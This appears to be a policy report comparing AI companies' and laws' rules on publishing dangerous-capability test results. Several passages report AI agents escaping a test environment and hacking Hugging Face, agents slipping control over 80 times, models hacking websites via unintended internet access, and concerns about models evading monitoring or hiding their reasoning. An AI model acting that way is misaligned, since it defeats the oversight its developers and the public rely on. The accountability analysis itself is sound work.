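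OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to saying in advance what a score will mean. It sets levels of performance on its quick tests beforehand, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold. The final decision is still a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. That practice would have produced a cautious answer in the invented study, where the confidence interval contained the 30-point threshold, but OpenAI does not promise to repeat it.

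### Promises with little about results

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework makes disclosure depend on what the company finds. If it finds that a model has reached a critical capability and poses a material risk to public safety that its safeguards don't address, it "aims" to share information with the appropriate governments. The clause doesn't commit the company to telling the public, or to telling anyone about a model that doesn't meet these conditions. Google does publish model cards, but this clause doesn't require them.

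The Seoul signatories agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, including the commitment to assess risks. They made an exception for information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and left each company to weigh the harm against the benefit. Companies published frameworks as a result, which is most of what the commitments specified.

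The latest voluntary agreement has even less to do with publication. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, including in cybersecurity and biology, and to have internal teams and outside auditors check their controls. The reports go to a committee of each company's board, and a company could keep every promise in the accord without telling the public anything about its tests. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only "a start".

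### The reporting tiers for biology tests

The most specific guidance on what to disclose about a biology test comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three levels. The public gets the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get details of the threat, methods and analysis. Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets stay with the developer and a few others who need them, sometimes including a government.

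In the hypothetical study, the company would publish how many people succeeded with and without the model, and keep the detailed protocol within a trusted network. This division is sensible and close to the one in the study's own publication rule.

However, the Forum marks eight of the 18 items with an asterisk to show that their level may change with the result. The public would normally see four of these, including the models tested and the main findings. A finding that confirms a specific new biological threat, or a weakness that attackers could exploit, may therefore be withheld from the public. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. If they conclude that the model lacks the capability, some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness than usual, so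 that outsiders can check the reassuring claim.

Each half of this makes sense by itself, but together they mean that readers get the least evidence when a company makes its most alarming claim. A company can announce a "high" risk level without any figures and still comply with the guidance, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has exaggerated. The scheme therefore protects against false reassurance much better than it protects against exaggeration.

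As with any rule that depends on the results, the changing tiers can also let readers infer what a company has withheld. But if the company still publishes the risk level, leaving out the details reveals little more.

The guidance is also unclear about whether a company should name a dangerous model that people are already using, and a company could cite it to support either choice. In one passage the Forum recommends naming any publicly available model, because outside experts could then help fix the problem. In another it advises against naming a model if tests revealed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks.

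The Forum suggests that companies could share a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. This would be worth copying into a binding rule because, like Project Zero's deadline, it would stop a temporary secret from becoming permanent. Many experts thought companies should publish how they tried to draw out a model's abilities (elicitation), but too few agreed for the Forum to recommend it. As a compromise, it suggests that companies could publish the number of hours they spent, which may be the most important missing fact when a model scores low.

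### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

| Law | What a large developer must publish about test results | What it may leave out | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
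| California, SB 53 | Summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, by the day of release | What it needs to withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Summaries of its risk assessments, by the day of release | Sensitive details, with an explanation | $1 million for a first violation |
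| EU code of practice | A summary of its model report, with a high-level description of the results, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller developers of these models must also publish a transparency report, but it only has to include basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

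The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no minimum length or form for the summary of results. It doesn't require the summary to include the number of participants, the score, the threshold or any comparison with people working without the model. A one-sentence summary might not break the law.

The law covers only assessments that a company carries out under its own framework, so the company also has some control over which results count. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, so a company that gives a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would probably have to publish a transparency report. A company that keeps a model to itself would instead have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another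 reasonable schedule that it chooses. California's public records law does not cover these summaries, so journalists cannot request them.

A dangerous test result is not an incident under the law either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The definition covers real harm, some thefts and losses of control that injure people, and models that deceive their developers outside a test designed to provoke deception. A study showing that a model makes beginners much better at growing dangerous viruses meets none of these conditions.

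California's law is stricter than Anthropic's policy about redaction. Companies may redact only for the reasons listed in the law, and they must describe and justify each omission as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. No official checks the omissions at publication, but an investigator could later compare the two versions. These limits apply only to documents published to comply with the law. Anthropic's risk reports go further than the law requires, and the company handles requirements that differ from its policy in separate documents, so Anthropic's longer list of reasons may still apply to much of what it publishes.

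SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as concealing one. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most exaggerations by people who sincerely believe them. California's attorney general enforces the law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. New York's RAISE Act also penalises false or misleading statements by developers.

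New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act exempts companies that only use or build on other developers' models. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, reports that large developers may redact sensitive details but must explain the redactions and keep full records. Penalties are capped at $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

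New York has one advantage in that it will have a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations under the act (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The office could choose to specify what a summary of results must contain, which legislators in both states left open.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If auditors can see the unpublished results, they could compare them with the published summaries.

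The EU code has the widest gap between what officials see and what the public sees. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a full model report for each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and need not publish one for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. Because of this exemption, publication depends partly on the result, although a regulator can check whether a company has used the exemption properly.

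The AI Act's fines are far larger than the American ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, against $1 million for one violation in California. A developer deciding whether to hide a bad result weighs the fine against a delayed launch, and a $1 million fine is small beside the revenue from a major model. American prosecutors might bring a case for several violations at once, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine.

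### What a company would have to say about a given result

Two versions of the invented study show which texts govern its result and which govern only its subject and date. In the first, the uplift is 18 points, the interval contains the threshold of 30, and the company releases the model. In the second, 65 of the 100 people with the model succeed instead of 38. The uplift is 45 points, with an interval from about 33 to 57, so the model has clearly crossed the threshold, and the company keeps it for internal use.

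| Text | 18 points, model released | 45 points, model kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The result, by the next risk report, with the company's view of whether it crossed the threshold | Nothing, unless the model also poses greater risks of misalignment or automated research |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Results for the biology category, at launch | No clear duty to tell the public |
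| Google DeepMind's framework | Nothing | An aim to tell governments, if the safeguards leave a material risk |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of the result, by release | A confidential summary to the state, if the assessment covers internal use |
| EU code of practice | A high-level description, unless the model counts as similarly safe | Nothing to the public |
| Frontier Model Forum's tiers (advice only) | Both groups' success rates, the participants' backgrounds and the limitations | Perhaps only an overall risk level |

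For released models, Anthropic, OpenAI and the state laws come closest to a publication rule that doesn't depend on the results. They require some account of the results by a date that outsiders can check. Google DeepMind, the Forum and the EU code let the amount disclosed depend on what the company finds. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord specify only which topics to cover.

None of the texts determines what a company must conclude from its result. A company could report the 18 points as well below its threshold or as nearly doubling beginners' success, and either description would satisfy every disclosure duty in the table. The company would not have to call the result unresolved, give the interval or run a larger study. Anthropic must say whether it thinks it crossed the threshold, but it forms that view after seeing the result and can revise the threshold, as it and other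 developers have done. The state bans on misleading statements would constrain the wording only if a court found one of the descriptions misleading, and the company could reply that both are true.

None of these texts clearly requires a company to tell the public about a dangerous biology result from a model it keeps in-house. The strongest legal duty is California's requirement for a confidential summary, which at least informs an official of the finding.

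## Publication promises compared with what was published

Outsiders can check many of these promises because AI models' release dates and what developers publish about them are public. Researchers have scored many companies at once, and watchdog groups have documented individual failures. Both methods detect missing reports more reliably than missing results, because a report that omits an embarrassing test looks the same as a complete one.

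### Scoring companies from public documents

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more signed over the following year. One commitment was to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 companies against them, using only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024.

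A zero in this audit means that the search found no document proving that the company had kept the commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), but a company with excellent security might have good reason to say little about it. Apple scored lowest overall, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

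A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for public reporting than for other commitments, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to report. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting, and one is whether the company reports its safety evaluations. None of the seven concerns timing, so a company that published a month late would get the same mark as one that published on the day. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators lose information. They recommend that future agreements specify what evidence would show that a company had kept each promise.

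Other researchers have scored the text of 12 safety frameworks that companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median, so an impossibly high standard is not the only reason for the low scores. Scoring the text can identify weak promises, but it can't establish whether companies kept them. The most useful finding for publication rules is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether the company has kept them.

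The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey.

| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Scoring | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded A to F by reviewers |
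| Evidence | Companies' own documents up to the end of 2024 | The frameworks' text | Public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Mean of 53% | Median of 18% | Z.ai, fifth of nine, D- |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing in the index. The ten indicators behind that grade include publishing the standing instructions given to chatbots, supporting regulation, endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence and answering the institute's own survey. A company could do well on most of these and still publish very little about its dangerous capability tests, which the index grades under risk assessment. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey.

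The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers can build in their own safety controls. That objection may be fair for some of the safety grades, but it doesn't excuse thin reporting, because such a company can publish its test results as easily as any other.

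Unlike a single audit, the index can show when a company goes back on a promise, because it appears twice a year and 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition. The summer edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near specified danger levels. Those pledges concern building models rather than publishing results, but the same companies write their own publication promises and can revise them too.

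### Specific promises and their dates

A company can fail to keep a publication promise in four ways: it can publish the document late, never publish it, leave parts out, or reinterpret the promise so that it no longer applies. The table classifies the main public cases and includes promises that Anthropic kept.

| Promise | Due | What happened | Company's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: repeat its capability tests every three months | 2024 | It finished one round three days late | It reported the delay itself and said the extra time improved the tests | Late |
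| xAI: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | It published a draft of mostly placeholders that month and a fuller version in August | None reported | Late |
| Z.ai: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | It had published none by June 2026 | None reported | Missing |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No day set; usually at release (25 March 2025) | It published a model card on 16 April | The release was experimental | Late |
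| OpenAI: report on GPT-4.1 | No day set; usually at release (14 April 2025) | It published no system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model | Missing |
| Google: evaluate major upgrades, here to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode | 12 February 2026 | It published no new evaluation; a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later | The existing evaluations applied, and extra tests found the model safe | Reinterpreted |
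| OpenAI: assess models by risk tier and publish details | June, July and September 2026 | It published system cards without tiers | It is "confident" that it complies with the law | Incomplete, but disputed |
| Anthropic: sabotage risk report for models clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | No day set | It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 | | Kept |
| Anthropic: risk report every three to six months | August 2026 at the latest | It published reports in February and August | | Kept |
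| Anthropic: report on a much riskier internal model | Within 30 days of the finding | Outsiders don't know whether it has made such a finding | | Unknown |

In spring 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, for three weeks before it published a safety document. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for such reports, so Google could be late by the industry's custom without breaking the letter of its promise. The same gap would probably violate California's SB 53, which now requires a report by the day of release.

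OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 also has some support in the original wording of the White House commitments. The first seven companies to sign, including OpenAI, limited the commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 didn't qualify. That argument is weak because OpenAI decides which of its models count, and because people who rely on a model need to know about its risks just as much when a rival has a stronger one.

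Z.ai's missing framework is a clearer breach than either, and it has attracted much less attention. By signing the Seoul commitments in 2024, the Chinese company, formerly Zhipu AI, promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that the company still had none.

### Google's Deep Think upgrade

In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

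The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to the group's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first said that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety tests, which showed that the upgrade was fit for release.

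Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, this time with a model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on this model, so users had a frontier model for a week before anyone outside Google could read its evaluation. The timing makes this plausible, but the puzzle scores are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare a mode designed for long reasoning with the ordinary model.

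Google may have kept its promise as written. The promise required Google to evaluate the upgrade, and Google says it did. If so, the fault lies in the promise, which did not require Google to publish the results. Google's first answer still counts against the company, because that answer relied on the old evaluations for a product whose performance had visibly changed.

### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

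The accusation against OpenAI has more legal weight than the others because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. The allegation is based on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, which covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have assigned each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in every category.

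OpenAI published no tiers for any of its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The omission was therefore a consistent practice and not an oversight with one model. OpenAI did publish evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which it says is still the foundation of its approach.

The omission matters little to readers in the case of cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the older framework, meaning that the model can carry out advanced attacks by itself. The newer framework's top tier describes nearly the same ability, so a reader can guess that Astra belongs there.

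A loss-of-control rating has no such substitute. The Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself, but not the wider risk that humans can no longer direct a model or shut it down. Readers had an unusually good reason to want that rating, because in July OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI has published much of the evidence behind a loss-of-control rating, but not the rating itself. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users or behaves differently when it suspects a test. It also includes alignment evaluations by two outside organisations and about 12 pages on whether the model can evade monitoring. Under the newer framework, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it works about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can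 reliably evade detection. Because the system card includes tests of the second condition, OpenAI's reporting on loss of control is incomplete rather than missing.

Whether the omission is illegal depends on the framework's wording, which has several qualifications. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the Midas Project is asking for a rating that doesn't exist in that category. OpenAI also promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but doesn't specify that the details include the tier.

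Other passages favour the Midas Project. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for every category when it decides whether to accept a model's risks. If it did so for Astra's loss-of-control risk, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of that assessment by the day of release. If it did not, it departed from its framework, which SB 53 also forbids. OpenAI's best reply is that the sections on alignment and monitoring are the summary, under other headings, and a court might accept that.

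OpenAI could have settled most of the dispute by adding a few ratings to each system card. Two months after the accusation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which again groups capability results under the Preparedness Framework's headings for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that its own wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI is responsible for writing a clear rule, so its own ambiguous wording is a poor defence against a second accusation.

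### Reports that Anthropic delivered

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports describe how a model pursuing the wrong goals could cause harm and what Anthropic has done to prevent it. Anthropic published a version of the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and linked it to the earlier promise in its policy log.

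Anthropic's policy required this kind of analysis only for models that crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the company had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not. It wrote the report anyway, because it was finding that conclusion harder to support and considered the assessments behind it "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4.6 fell short of the trigger, which was a model "clearly exceeding" an older one, but it didn't.

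Anthropic published its first periodic risk report the same month and its second in August. The August report covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic's policy requires publication at most 30 days after a report's cutoff date, so this one was due by mid-August, within the six-month limit.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who at first doubted that the reports would be useful, reviewed all 186 pages of the second one as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He changed his mind, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. Among the facts the company volunteered were these:

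- Its training had often put pressure on the reasoning that models write out before answering, which could teach them to hide what they are thinking.
- It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during the production of a model.
- It had repeatedly trained models on transcripts in which an AI fakes good behaviour.
- Agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources.

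None of these disclosures helps to sell a model, and several give critics material to use against the company. They are good evidence that a regular report, due whatever the news, can lead a company to publish facts it would rather have kept private. But they are admissions about how Anthropic trains and supervises its models, which is different from publishing a bad score on a biology test just before a launch. The most flattering interpretation also assumes, as Mowshowitz says, that Anthropic didn't leave out something worse. METR, which later saw unpublished evidence, judged that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

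Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old tests after the trouble at OpenAI. A rule requiring it to publish every incident it knew of would not have disclosed these any earlier.

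The report's main weakness as a check on the company is that Anthropic wrote and judged it alone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, could request an outside review but hadn't done so.

### The 30-day rule for internal models

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic has kept its 30-day rule for riskier internal models. The August report disclosed two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Model 2, which Anthropic plans to keep for internal use, is "somewhat more capable".

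| Model | Score on Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for its researchers |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (internal only) | 62.8% |

The 30-day rule covers the risk that AI will automate AI research, so this 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is the figure that matters most. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress. Anthropic thought Model 2 wasn't a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If it therefore decided that the risks weren't significantly greater, the 30-day rule never applied and the scheduled report was enough. If it decided in early June, for example, that they were significantly greater, the report was at least a month late. Outsiders can't tell which happened because Anthropic hasn't published when it assessed Model 2 or when staff began using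 it.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

1. Anthropic determined more than 30 days earlier that such a model was much riskier and didn't publish an analysis, which would break the rule.
2. It made the determination recently, in which case the analysis could be due as late as Christmas.
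3. It hasn't made the determination, perhaps because it thinks that its safeguards keep the risk low or because the main danger is one the rule leaves out, such as cyberattacks.

Axios's report doesn't show whether Anthropic broke its rule, because employees' fears about release are different from a formal finding about internal use. There is therefore no public proof of a breach or of compliance. Anthropic could make its rule checkable by counting the reporting deadline from the day staff begin to use a model and publishing that date, even under a code name like Model 2. The company then couldn't delay a report by delaying its decision.

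### Why lists of failures mislead

Most lists of broken promises come from people who look for them. The Midas Project usefully tracks changes to AI companies' policies and violations of them, but it doesn't count the promises companies kept. Gallagher's account, written after 20 March 2026, criticises Anthropic at length for weakening its policy but doesn't mention the sabotage report that Anthropic had published in February as promised. The criticism may be right, but the omission gives readers a worse picture of Anthropic's reporting than the facts support.

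Companies that report their own failures also add to the list. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four shortfalls. Besides finishing tests three days late, it had replaced some planned tasks without updating the policy, left basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step, out of some tests, and not designed some tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this. Anthropic judged that every shortfall posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A critic could reasonably object to doubling the interval after a missed deadline. Still, a rival that never reviewed its own compliance would have had no such shortfalls to report.

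Vague promises distort the comparison further. Suppose one company makes 20 promises that outsiders can check and keeps 17, while another makes one and keeps it. A list of violations would show three for the first company and none for the second, although the first has told the public far more. DeepSeek has no published safety framework to violate, so it doesn't appear among the broken promises above, yet it received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index.

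SB 53 creates a similar incentive. Anthropic keeps its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. OpenAI put its tiers into the document that California can enforce, and now faces an accusation over them. Other companies could conclude that they should promise as little as possible in the enforceable document. A minimum standard for the contents of these frameworks would reduce that incentive.

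The bias in the other direction is probably larger, but nobody can measure it. Suppose a company runs 20 dangerous capability tests on each of ten models, omits the two worst results for each model, and publishes all ten system cards on release day. It has hidden 20 of its 200 results, but every audit of its public documents will find that it delivered ten reports on time. People noticed that GPT-4.1 had no system card only because they expected one. Researchers found unpublished antidepressant trials in a drug regulator's files, but no public body holds comparable files on AI tests.

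The cases above therefore can't show how often companies break their promises, but they do show which kinds of failure outsiders can detect. Anyone can identify a late report by checking its date, and an incomplete one if the company specified the contents in advance. Reinterpretation is harder to identify because someone has to compare the old wording with the new explanation, and the company can usually argue for its reading.

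### State enforcement

No penalty for breaching SB 53's publication duties appears to have been made public since the law took effect in January 2026. The Midas Project made its accusation in September in a published analysis, not a lawsuit. The state could fine OpenAI at most about $3 million for the three alleged violations if it pursued them. Gallagher values the company at $730 billion.

The breach of Hugging Face led to more direct action. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The same month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

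California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint's central claim is that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also accuses the company of misleading people by claiming to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and of breaking its own internal policies.

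This approach could matter for publication promises, although the case isn't about a missing report. A company can keep detailed promises out of the framework it writes for SB 53, but a law against misleading business practices can also apply to its other public statements. If the state wins on this point, a company could face legal risk when it doesn't follow its published voluntary safety policy. Companies might respond by writing more honest policies or shorter ones.

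The complaint also reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had not volunteered this number, and an audit of public documents could not have found it. The number counts incidents rather than capability results, but the state obtained it the way the FDA obtains unpublished drug trials, through its power over the company that holds the records.

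California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's description of the company's answers to subpoenas, which included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one side's allegations, and a company has legitimate reasons to resist a broad demand, such as protecting security details or preparing its defence. But if the account is accurate, even an official with subpoena power couldn't learn after several months what had happened in OpenAI's tests. A duty to keep a complete log of tests and incidents, and to show it to a named regulator on a fixed date, would have left much less to dispute.

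## What happened to thresholds when results came close

Companies wrote most of their capability thresholds before any of their models came near them, when strict promises were easy to make. Since 2025, test results have reached several of these thresholds. Each time, the company has had to keep its promise, change it or explain why it did not apply. The theory of time inconsistency predicts that companies will back out of their promises at this point.

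### A footnote in May 2025

Anthropic's policy used to sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It combined protections against misuse with a security standard for the model's weights, since a thief who had the weights could remove the other protections.

Until May 2025 the security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a government's control. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and logged this as a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3. The amendment removed what was arguably a requirement to guard against an engineer with authorised access to the weights who decided to sell them and had no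 link to any government.

The dates suggest that Anthropic could not meet its standard by launch day and so lowered it to one it could meet. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has described a confusion that could explain the change without bad faith. Some staff thought ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never covered them. The standard needed clarifying, but Anthropic chose the less demanding meaning just before it had to comply.

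Anthropic was stricter about the rating itself. It had no proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, but applied ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic presented its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, but the next version extended them to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

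On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that threshold. The nearest remaining threshold was the one that had been next, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

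GovAI compared the two versions and found that Anthropic had removed the language that implied a pause and its promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of a model past the junior-researcher threshold. Anthropic had also turned its most demanding security standard, designed to stop governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Its main justification was that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It kept its existing safeguards and added the periodic risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

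Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a year before Opus 4.6, though the timing again looks bad. Anthropic also gained less from dropping the lower threshold than it appears from the dates, because it had just published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that supplied much of the affirmative case.

In April Anthropic clarified that the new threshold refers to doubling the speed of AI progress as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. Readers had asked for a clearer definition, and the company said the substance hadn't changed significantly. But doubling the speed of progress is harder than doubling productivity, because researchers could work twice as fast without speeding up progress as much if, for example, they ran short of computing power.

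GovAI initially reacted negatively to the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. It had never thought a pause was likely, and it preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But it expected that a risk report admitting unacceptable danger while still justifying release would cause far less alarm than a pause. It also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let them believe a conditional promise was binding.

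### Karnofsky on the pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky felt enormous pressure under Anthropic's old policy to conclude that models lacked the abilities its thresholds covered and that safeguards were on track. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required security against government-backed thieves, which he believed Anthropic could not achieve in that time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over a threshold could badly damage the company, and he thought the public would gain little from it. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of this pressure.

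Few insiders have given such direct evidence of a motive to under-report dangerous capabilities. But Karnofsky had some reason to emphasise the pressure, because it was one of his arguments for a rewrite he had led.

He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that the risk is low and can't convince anyone that it is high. He expects this period to last a long time. A company that paused alone during it would look alarmist, and its competitors would benefit. He thinks people who have to carry out a rule that seems unreasonable to them may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

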